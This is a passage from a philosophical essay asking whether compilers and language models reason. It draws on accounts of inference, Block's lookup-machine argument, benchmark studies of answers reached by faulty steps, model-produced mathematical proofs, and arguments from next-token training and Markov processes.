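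They also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which subjects saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p got no easier. Simple association between the two halves of the statement should have worked in both directions, so the result suggests that something like modus ponens was operating without the subjects' awareness.

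Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic kind of step a *bare inferential transition*. The move from a state A to a state B is one if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does. "Bananas are often yellow" divides properly into words, and "Bana" is not one of its parts. A picture of a banana has no proper division, because any piece of it still shows something.
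2. The system has a built-in rule such that A fits the "if" part, and B fits the "then" part, because of how A and B are put together.
3. Nothing else intervenes to bring about the move.

A rule is built into a system if, barring breakdowns, the system produces a state that fits the rule's "then" part whenever a state fits its "if" part. The system needn't represent the rule, so the account avoids Carroll's regress in the same way the compiler does.

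The rule also has to be logical, meaning that it applies regardless of subject matter. A system that always went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would be following a rule about rain. Similarly, the constant folding that turned 2 × 3 into 6 when `f` was compiled doesn't obviously qualify, because its rule is about arithmetic.

Type inference comes very close. The type $a \to b$ has proper parts, and the application rule applies according to how they fit together, whether $b$ stands for invoices or chess positions. When the compiler runs normally, nothing else intervenes. The rule is formal even though the compiler doesn't use modus ponens whenever it could. With $a \to b$ and $a$ both available, it does nothing until the program applies a function of the first type to an argument of the second. This adds a condition to the "if" part of the rule, but the condition is about the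 structure of the program.

The compiler also passes the practical test that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use to tell inference from association. An association weakens when the two things keep appearing separately, and argument has no effect on it. Inference responds to evidence. For example, if you learn that bananas are red, you stop inferring that a banana is yellow. You could give the compiler a million programs that use `x` without `h`, and the type of `h x` would not change. But if you redefine `h` to return a value of a different type, the type of `h x` changes the next time you compile.

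The compiler may lack something that the three conditions take for granted. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume throughout that the states are mental representations and that the transitions run between thoughts. Their conditions separate inference from association in creatures that already think, and were never meant to identify which things think. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how the king and rook move in castling, but someone who moves them that way while dusting the board hasn't castled, because they aren't playing chess.

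One could say that the compiler infers. An inference is a single step, so one could still hold that the compiler does not reason, on the grounds that reasoning takes more than single steps, such as weighing alternatives. But anyone making the deflationary argument would then have to defend its first premise, that a compiler does not reason, in some such way, and could no longer rely on common opinion to support it.

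I think many readers of the account would agree that the conditions alone are too weak to use on machines, because they leave out whatever makes a state a thought.

Anyone who excludes the compiler because its states aren't thoughts also has to explain what makes a state a thought. They can't appeal to the form of the steps, because the compiler's steps already have the form of a proof. They will probably have to explain what gives symbols their content.

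### Content-independent procedures and hunting lions

Shea draws a broader distinction between content-specific and content-independent computation, which Millière and Buckner apply to language models. A *content-specific* computation is valid only for the things its inputs and outputs are about. Their examples are a network that maps certain patterns of pixels to the label "dog", and a language model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A *content-independent* procedure works the same way whatever its inputs are about.

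This matters because people can reason about things they barely understand. Boghossian's example is a Malament–Hogarth space-time. Few people know what one is, but if you tell them that such a space-time has no Cauchy surface, and that $x$ is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, they will confidently conclude that $x$ has no Cauchy surface. They didn't learn this inference separately from the one about rain.

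Content independence doesn't require sentence-like states or a logical rule, so it is easier to satisfy than the conditions for a bare inferential transition. Type inference satisfies it, but so does a program that sorts names alphabetically, which hardly anyone would call reasoning. Content independence is therefore too broad to define reasoning, although it may well be part of what makes reasoning flexible.

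It may also leave out steps that seem to depend on what words mean, such as the step from "this apple is red" to "this apple is coloured". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that anyone who really infers this also uses the thought that red things are coloured, which turns the step into modus ponens. Without that thought, they hold, the step is only an association. They treat this claim as an empirical bet, since it implies that repeated exposure to one idea without the other could break the link.

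Cameron Buckner's 2019 account of inference sets a minimum standard that animals without language can meet. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) retells its main example. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, which can kill with a kick, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there judges that the scene resembles earlier successful hunts, and acts on that judgment. Buckner counts this as inference, though it relies on similarity to past cases rather than a formal rule, and no sharp line separates it from association.

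Boghossian's objection to Hilary Kornblith's related view also applies here. Kornblith contrasts a frog, which keeps swallowing pellets that roll past as if they were flies, with a piping plover, which feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for animals that have proved harmless. Kornblith counts the plover's behaviour as reasoning because it depends on the content of the bird's stored information. Boghossian answers that the depressive's gloomy thought also depends on the content of the cheerful one. A defender of Buckner can reply that the lioness's judgment adjusts to circumstances in a way that the depressive's habit doesn't, which is a real difference, though one of degree.

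Unlike the lioness, the OCaml compiler doesn't compare `compose` with functions it has processed before, and it doesn't improve with experience. So it doesn't meet the conditions of the least demanding account of inference, even though it nearly meets those of a much stricter one. Compilers may still infer in some other way, since a lower bound on inference describes only one modest way of doing it.

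### What a language model would need

Anyone can look up the rules a compiler follows, but any rules a language model follows are somewhere in its billions of weights. For language models, the accounts therefore give only conditional answers about whether a step counts as reasoning.

To satisfy the taking condition, a model would first need beliefs, or something close to them. Millière and Buckner point out that a model with none can't reason in this sense. It would also have to reach its conclusions *because* it took the premises to support them. If a model works through the C function `f` and writes "since x is 6, the test succeeds", the word "since" doesn't establish that it reached the conclusion this way. Boghossian rejects the idea that your reasons are whatever you would cite if asked. What you cite may be very good evidence of your reason, but whether it was your reason depends on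 what led you to the conclusion at the time.

Boghossian also quotes Philip Pettit, who argued in 2007 that robots cannot reason because they can't ask themselves questions, such as whether propositions are consistent, and attend to the answers out of a desire to get their beliefs right. Current models can write "does this follow?", answer no, and change course. Whether that meets Pettit's condition depends on whether the model is asking anything when it writes the question, and on whether it wants anything. Shea's version is easier to test. It requires a model to have an internal signal of how well a step follows, and the signal must affect what the model does next.

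To make a bare inferential transition, a model would need internal states with sentence-like parts and a rule that operates on those parts regardless of what they stand for. The text a model reads and writes has such parts, but the model might still get from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained" to "the streets are wet" only because those words often occur together. For the step to count, the form of the sentences would have to produce the conclusion. The rule could come from training rather than from a programmer, because "built in" describes how a system works, not how it came to work that way. Experiments on the internals of trained networks give some evidence for such rules and some against.

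A model that makes mistakes could still be reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for misinference, where a system has a rule but another system, or a fault at a lower level, interferes with it. For example, a model might apply modus ponens correctly except when the conclusion is absurd. It might have the rule but also a tendency to avoid absurd sentences, which sometimes overrides the rule. Or it might have no rule and just be good at identifying plausible sentences.

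A model with a content-independent procedure would use the same internal process for rain and Malament–Hogarth space-times, not just give correct answers about both. According to Millière and Buckner, a model reaches Buckner's lower bound only if its transitions follow generalisable procedures that respond to structure in its vectors, instead of triggering memorised responses. The procedures needn't be logical, and the vectors needn't resemble sentences. A network that learns from examples is a more natural candidate for this than a type checker. So if Buckner is right about inference, models and compilers may differ in a way that is relevant to reasoning, contrary to the second premise of the deflationary argument.

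### From facts about words to facts about the world

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that none of these conditions will help, because a model's inferences would be hopeless even if it made some. Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

This argument is valid, since anything that implies a contradiction is false. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the premises entail the conclusion or at least confirm it. Stoljar and Zhang support the second premise by arguing that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would be about patterns of words. If the model concluded that Paris is in France, its premise would be something like "'France' often follows 'Paris is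 in'", which they think is no reason to believe anything about Paris. If the model instead drew conclusions about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would not be thinking about the world.

One can doubt the second premise. Most people who have never been to Paris also learned from words where it is. If every atlas contains a certain sentence, that is a fact about words, but it is also good evidence about Paris for someone who understands the sentence and trusts atlases. Stoljar and Zhang therefore need the stronger claim that a model has no beliefs that could link the words to the place. Whether that claim is true again depends on whether the model's states are about anything other than words.

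Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. A teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that the main theories of inference also allow for incorrect inferences. Someone can wrongly take premises to support a conclusion, a system could have a fallacy built in as its rule, and the lioness can misjudge the depth of the sand. On their view, an irrational model would still be thinking, but badly.

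This doesn't quite answer the argument, because Stoljar and Zhang can agree that a thinker makes some bad inferences. They claim that if *none* of a system's supposed inferences were correct, it would be better to say that it wasn't a thinker. Refuting that would take a thinker whose inferences are all incorrect. Building in the fallacy that Gottlieb and colleagues suggest, affirming the consequent, wouldn't produce one. An example of the fallacy is inferring "it rained" from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet". Wet streets do make rain more likely, so by Stoljar and Zhang's standard the premises often confirm the conclusion.

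A system that goes from "if F then G" and "F" to "not G" would be wrong every time, but it could still meet all three conditions for a bare inferential transition if its states were thoughts. Stoljar and Zhang would deny that they are. The three conditions can't settle whether the states are thoughts, for the same reason that they couldn't settle whether the OCaml compiler infers.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably associate rather than infer. On their test, a transition is probably an association if only repeated exposure or reward and punishment will change it, and reasons won't. Further pretraining looks to them like exposure. A toy model that has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop writing "furiously" after "sleep" once it has trained on enough of Wikipedia. Fine-tuning looks to them like reward and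 punishment. A model stops telling users "that's a stupid question" after human judges give such replies low scores. Changing the temperature doesn't target any particular transition, so they compare it to putting electrodes in someone's brain.

That leaves conversation, which looks much more like giving reasons. A model shown that 1 goes to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7 will give 9 for 4. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they argue that the model can't be responding to reasons. In their view, a thinker responds to a reason only if the thinker believes it, and a model's beliefs would be in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

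The weak point is the claim about where beliefs have to be. Early in their paper, Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments as thoughts alongside standing beliefs, and nothing they say rules out a passing judgment being in the network's temporary activity. A person with severe amnesia can hear two premises and draw the conclusion, even if no trace of either remains an hour later. Fixed weights are not a sign of association either, because on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account the rule is supposed to stay fixed while the premises change, as the OCaml compiler's code stays fixed while it works out one type after another.

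## Outputs: what a correct answer shows about how it was reached

Most people who think that language models reason have seen only the models' answers. They haven't checked whether a model takes its premises to support its conclusion, or whether it has modus ponens built in. We usually judge other people by what they say and do too, so anyone who thinks that answers are not enough needs an argument. The best-known one dates from 1981.

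### A machine that looks everything up

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* begins by repairing the test, because human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

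Block therefore drops the judge and considers a better version of the idea, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others, so the argument applies directly to reasoning.

The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers could keep only those in which the second party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store them in a machine. When you typed a sentence, the machine would find the stored conversations that begin with it, pick one at random and type out the second line. When you answered, it would find the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and type out the fourth line of one of them.

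The argument then runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine has that capacity.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

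The third premise needs the most support. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but you can't judge from them how well Jones plays chess.

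Block considers the machine unintelligent because searching a list and reading out the next line is too simple a process. Copying isn't quite the reason, since he adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and no programmers had ever existed. He admits that he can't say how rich the processing has to be. He doesn't require it to resemble ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently.

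### A table too big to build

Suppose that a conversation is only 100 words long and uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The number of possible strings is

$$10{,}000^{100} = (10^4)^{100} = 10^{400}.$$

Most strings of 100 words are gibberish, but even if only ten words on average could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be $10^{100}$ sensible strings, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Saying 100 words takes less than a minute. For a full hour, Block considers an estimate of $10^{1500}$ strings.

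He also describes a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the user might say, so the number of branches depends only on the user's words. If the user types 50 of the 100 words, the tree has $10{,}000^{50} = 10^{200}$ branches, which is still far too many to store.

Block argues that his machine works as a counterexample even though it could not be built, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. The machine cannot be built because physics limits how much information fits in a given space. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, but that would not make the machine any more intelligent.

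This reply works against the definition, but it doesn't show that good answers are poor *evidence* of reasoning. The table is too large to build, so any real machine that replies sensibly to whatever you type for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. A language model with a trillion weights has $10^{12}$ numbers to store everything it needs, while the tree for a very short chat has $10^{200}$ branches. So philosophers such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend attributing mental states to language models based on their behaviour, can accept Block's argument and still treat behaviour as evidence.

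One could also build this point into the definition of intelligence. Block says that the philosopher Daniel Dennett favoured defining it as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block seems right to answer that this concedes his point, since restricting how a machine searches restricts its inner processing.

Block is less convincing when he offers a second machine to refute the new definition. This machine works out a person's replies by computing the path of every particle in their body, and it needs no more equipment to do this for a year than for an hour. Block thinks that it wouldn't be intelligent either, but he concedes that his case is incomplete. The complaint that the lookup machine's processing is too simple certainly doesn't apply to this one.

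Real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a modest store of conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. This hybrid is more realistic than the complete table, and it is the one a sceptic about language models should have in mind. A model can't have stored every answer, but it might have stored a great many, along with tricks for adapting them to new questions.

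### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion, from *competence*, what their underlying abilities would allow without tiredness, distraction or limited memory. Block considers an objection based on this distinction. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, our mechanisms for understanding language can handle sentences of any length, even though boredom or death stops us in practice. The lookup machine cannot produce any more replies after its hour, however favourable the conditions. Block agrees, but points out that you can't describe this difference without talking about mechanisms, which is what he wanted to show.

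His reply also bears on *Behaviorism and psychologism*, which argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block stipulates that every reply the machine gives within the hour is sensible. After the hour, the machine stops replying while a person carries on, but people eventually stop too. To explain why the machine's silence counts against it and a person's doesn't, one has to say what made each of them stop.

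A single test score measures performance but doesn't show how a model reached its answers. The C function `f` from earlier sets `x` to 2 × 3 and returns `y` × 8 if `x` is greater than 5. A model that outputs 40 for `f(5)` may have worked through the function, or it may have multiplied `y` by 8 and ignored the condition. Changing `2 * 3` to `2 * 2` helps tell these apart. Now `x` is 4, the condition is false, and the right answer is 0, but a model that ignores the condition will still output 40. Another check is to rename `x` to `banana`, which shouldn't change the answer.

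Stored answers are little help with variations like these. The question has five numbers one could change: the 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the function and the input, 5. If each can be any whole number from 1 to 100, there are $100^5$, or ten billion, versions of the question. A model that does well on a random sample of them almost certainly has some general method.

A C compiler would get every version right. Given `2 * 2`, it produces code that returns 0, and bananas don't affect its output. So varied questions are good evidence that a system has a general procedure for a kind of problem, but they don't show whether following that procedure is reasoning.

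A correct answer may also come from the wrong procedure. In the Santa Fe Institute study by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, models relied on shortcuts to solve visual analogies. To take an invented case, suppose each example in a puzzle shows several shapes and then only the largest of them. If the largest shape is always blue, the rule "keep the blue shape" fits the examples as well as the intended rule. If the largest shape is also blue in the test picture, a model that uses the colour rule will answer correctly. Making that shape red would reveal that the model was using the wrong rule. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason" so that you can trust these systems.

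Her study predates the models of late 2026, and reports of failure go out of date quickly. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the result came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Bubeck promotes OpenAI's models to scientists, so he isn't neutral. The website for SimpleBench, a test made up of trick questions and everyday situations, once said that ordinary people outperformed every model. Nine people had averaged 83.7%, and the best model, Claude Fable, had scored 81.9%. The team has since crossed out that claim.

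The most recent evidence of simple failures comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, in 136 families of four closely related questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The team tested 18 models and scored them in several ways:

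| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when one success in four tries is enough | 100% |
| Families solved when every try must succeed | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail because they lack the ability (competence) or because they use it inconsistently (performance). For the top five models, the results suggest inconsistency. Occasional slips alone would produce much of the drop to 85.8%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time ($0.97^4 \approx 0.89$).

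The exam is weak evidence that models don't reason. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may just be perceiving them poorly. The questions also weren't a fair sample of easy questions, because the first in each family was included only if at least one of five models had failed it in at least one of four tries, and the failure looked absurd. The results do show that one correct answer to an easy question is a poor guide to whether the next will be correct, which matters if you plan to rely on the model.

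### Right answers with wrong steps

Most tests of reasoning still score only the final answer. If a model writes that 2 × 3 is 7, that 7 is greater than 5, and that `f(5)` is therefore 40, it gets full marks despite the arithmetic error, because 40 is the correct answer.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often language models' solutions to difficult physics questions contain reasoning errors despite reaching the correct answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. The figure is approximate because reviewers often disagreed about whether there was an error or where it was, and the lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases.

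Faulty reasoning is still reasoning, but these cases show that a faulty argument can lead to a correct answer, and that a test of final answers won't detect the fault.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose testing the process instead. They distinguish three ways of getting an answer right. The first is memorisation. If a question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, you either know the term "appeal to ignorance" or you don't. The second, which they call comprehension, relies on learned associations. When asked where Sammy should go to find people, a model can pick "populated areas" because "populated" is associated with "people". The third is reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate steps.

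Two models can get the same score on a school maths problem in different ways. A model that has seen three problems of that type may need to reason to solve a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may need only something like muscle memory to solve the next.

In their definition, a search starts from an input $x$ and passes through a series of states:

$$s_1 = g_1(x), \quad s_2 = g_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = g_k(s_{k-1}).$$

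Each $g$ is a step, and the search stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition. It is a search because the choice of the next step and the time to stop both depend on what has been found so far, so a fixed sequence of five steps doesn't count.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend scoring a model's written steps separately for validity and faithfulness. Steps are *valid* if each is correct and they are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They are *faithful* if they reflect the information the model actually relied on, which is harder to establish.

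These measures would expose a lookup table, a lucky guess, or a solution whose errors cancel out, but a compiler would do extremely well on them. LLVM's constant propagation pass skipped part of `f` only because it had determined that the test was true. On a different function, it would have taken different steps, and perhaps more of them. It stops when it has nothing left to revise. This process is a search by the formal definition, its steps are valid unless the compiler has a bug, and a log of them would be faithful because those steps produce the output.

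Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search for a connection between *concepts*, and one could deny that a compiler has any. But neither of their measures tests for concepts, so anyone who uses the measures to show that language models reason, yet thinks compilers don't, needs another reason for treating the two differently.

### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, including the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a brief time, so at a typical moment it is much less focused than in the worst case.

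杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 and that OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, followed the next day. The key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which experts still have to turn into understanding.

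The models can't have retrieved this proof of the local smoothing conjecture from memory, because nobody had proved the conjecture in every dimension before. By contrast, when Block's machine makes a pun, you can ask which programmer thought of it, and when Jones plays a fine move, you can ask which grandmaster played it first.

The Lean version also rules out the kind of flaw that Yeadon and colleagues found, since a single invalid step would have made the check fail. The models can't have found the proof by blind trial and error either, because of the same arithmetic that makes Block's table impossible. If a text of only 100 words has $10^{400}$ possible versions, a program that generated random text for Lean to check would never finish. Something in the system must have steered the search towards promising ideas.

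The proof doesn't show how the models found the auxiliary equation. Finished proofs leave out failed attempts, so we can't tell from this one whether the models tried a dozen approaches or a million. They might have used either of two methods that human mathematicians also use, working out what the equation had to do and then constructing one that did it, or trying variations on equations that had helped with similar problems until one worked.

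Outsiders have little besides the answer to show them how a model reached it. For another 2026 result, a solution to the unit distance problem, OpenAI published a summary of the model's chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. According to Quanta, the company hasn't released its reasoning models' raw chains of thought since 2024.

Sceptics can accept these results and still doubt that the models reason. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On his hypothesis, models have absorbed so many examples of solutions that they can assemble a plausible new one, which something else can then verify.

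Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) take a firmer view in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They write that a language model "proves nothing", and argue that models seem to reason because they learned from text in which people reasoned. If you ask why your car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and settle on the battery. People have written that explanation many times in similar form, and the model reproduces the pattern. They compare a model that does well on a test to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can match a new problem to them, but who may fail if the problem has a twist.

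Their explanation is plausible for the car. It may also partly explain the local smoothing proof, since the models presumably learned their mathematics from what mathematicians had written. But Floridi and colleagues also expect the appearance of reasoning to break down when a problem goes well beyond the training text, and it didn't break down here. The student in their comparison would have to match patterns so well that they proved a theorem their teachers could not prove. We would normally say that such a student could reason, unless we had learned something surprising about how they did it. Much of the evidence Floridi and colleagues give also comes from older models. In one experiment, for example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments.

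Floridi and colleagues hold that models only generate candidate explanations and that any real testing has to come from outside, so they could reply that Lean established the theorem. But the models produced their proof the day before the Lean version existed, and Lean can only accept or reject a proof that something else has come up with.

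## Construction: what the way a system was made shows about what it does

A finished proof doesn't show how a model found it, and companies rarely publish the steps it took. But the way engineers make language models is well known, and many people think this settles whether the models reason. They infer how a model works from how it was made. Sceptics point out that engineers trained the models only to predict the next token, while enthusiasts point out that the models learned from an enormous record of people reasoning.

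*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) divides the sceptical arguments into superfluity arguments and exclusion arguments. According to superfluity arguments, training already explains what a model does, so there is no need to suppose it has a mind. According to exclusion arguments, training is the wrong kind of history, so nothing a model does could be evidence of a mind.

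### Predicting the next token

Millière and Buckner call it the *redescription fallacy* to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and so can't reason, from the fact that its developers pretrained it to predict tokens. They argue that this inference leaves out the training that comes after pretraining, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

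Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, illustrate the first error with two household products. Play-Doh went on sale as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and now it is a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company developed it to displace water and doesn't seem to have changed the formula to make it lubricate better. On the paper's view, it is therefore still just a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh because, after pretraining, developers optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

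This is a good answer to a claim about what models are for. It helps less with the question of whether they reason, since a lookup table that developers had refined to answer questions would have the same function.

The second error matters more here. The formula for the pretraining loss doesn't specify how the model arrives at its predictions. Suppose a web page contains the C function `f` from earlier, then the words "`f(5)` returns", then "40". Predicting "40" is both a next-token task and the task of working out what `f` does. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give the example of completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model could do well on such examples by memory, by a shortcut or by working them out. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares describing a model by its training objective to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water",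 which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the valley.

The best-known version of the slogan claims less than the fallacy does. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what models do, but also calls it noteworthy that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the slogan to the gene's-eye view in biology, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Some stretches of DNA are copied more often than the rest of the genome, and spread even though they disrupt how it works. To explain what happens to them, biologists have to consider selection on whole genomes as well as on single genes. Similarly, saying that a model assembles its text one token at a time leaves out the organisation that makes the text a sensible answer. Suppose one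 model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first answers questions about 1970s pitchers well and questions about whisking eggs badly.

They also point to a mathematical link between reinforcement learning and natural selection. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a response that succeeds becomes more likely, much as a type of animal that leaves more offspring becomes more common. The link is looser for pretraining, where the algorithm directly adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely, without the model first having to try something.

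Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but it produced the brains of mathematicians, who do more than reproduce. It also produced barnacles, which don't reason, so knowing that something came from selection doesn't settle whether it reasons. The same is true of training.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that a superfluity argument succeeds only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation that the model reasons, and is the better of the two. Often they don't compete. Signals between neurons explain why a student writes "0" on a test, but the student may still have worked out the answer. The explanation from training also isn't clearly better. "It predicted the next token" fits any reply a model could give about `f(5)`, including 40, 0 and "Tuesday". The hypothesis that the model evaluates the condition in `f` rules out most of these replies.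 It also implies that changing `2 * 3` to `2 * 2` will change the answer to 0.

*Compilers and Language Models as Reasoners* grants that some superfluity arguments are stronger. Training text is full of people describing their feelings, which may fully explain why a model produces such descriptions. A sceptic could add that the text is also full of the word "therefore". That would explain why a model sounds like someone reasoning, but not why it reaches correct conclusions when a problem contains numbers it hasn't seen before.

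### What the programmers put in

Before anyone trained machines on text, the argument from origin was about programmers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him, because he guessed at results without calculating them properly and guessed wrong. He thought philosophers overlook this because they assume that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind.

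Compilers support his point. The people who wrote LLVM's constant propagation pass knew the rule, but they had never seen `f` and didn't know that its last line could never run. Language models fit Lovelace's claim even less well, since nobody at OpenAI knew how to order a machine to prove the local smoothing conjecture. Turing expected something like this of learning machines, and wrote that their teachers would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them.

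But surprise is cheap. Weather simulations surprise the people who program them, and nobody thinks that the simulations reason.

### Language models as Markov chains

Højer gives a more mathematical argument. In a Markov process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state, not on how the process got there. A language model fits this definition if you take its state to be the text in its context window, which is the most it can read at once. $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ denotes the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens after a text $x$.

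Højer then asks what logic could amount to in such a system. One part of the answer is that changes to the text that make no logical difference should make almost no difference to the output. If $t$ is such a change, then

$$d\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\; \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $\varepsilon$ is small. Renaming the variable `x` in `f` to `banana`, for example, should leave the probability of "40" about where it was. The other part is that when a conclusion $y$ follows from $x$ by a rule such as modus ponens, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, with $\delta$ small.

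Training makes the model match the statistics of its training text but doesn't enforce either condition, so any consistency the model has comes from regularities in that text. Højer concludes that models perform inference in the statistician's sense, roughly prediction from data, but do not reason, because reasoning means thinking logically and systematically.

But every computer with a finite memory is a Markov process. In 1950 Turing described discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone holds a lever. A small table gives the next position for each current position and lever setting. A digital computer has such a table too, but it is too large for anyone to write out. The machine then running at Manchester had about $2^{165{,}000}$ possible states, or roughly $10^{50{,}000}$. In such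 a machine each state leads to the next with probability 1. Turing also allowed for computers with a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die, and for them the probabilities fall between 0 and 1.

A laptop running a C compiler or the proof checker Lean is a Markov process, so a machine can be a Markov process and still follow logic strictly. The Markov description probably fits people too, if a brain can be in only finitely many distinguishable states.

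Someone might answer that a language model's chain is special because its state is a window of text. But an ordinary program that printed out its whole memory after every step would fit that description too, if the window could hold the printout. And the window can be big. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them, there are

$$(10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$$

possible states. Mathematicians call such a process "memoryless", but here the state can include several novels' worth of text, and everything the model has written so far in working on a problem.

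Højer could drop the Markov property and rely on the claim that nothing enforces the logic in a language model, since any rules it has came from statistics, while programmers wrote Lean's. But the origin of a rule doesn't determine how strictly a system follows it. A network that learned modus ponens from examples might apply it without exception, and only examining the network could show whether it does.

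It is also doubtful that reasoners must meet the two conditions. Højer cites Tversky and Kahneman for the principle that irrelevant changes shouldn't affect a rational person's decisions, but their experiments showed that such changes often affect real people's decisions. Even an ideal logician would fail the second condition, since someone who believes that the streets are wet if it rained, and that it rained, may reasonably go on to talk about lunch. A C compiler, however, meets the first condition perfectly for renamed variables.

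### Being optimised and optimising

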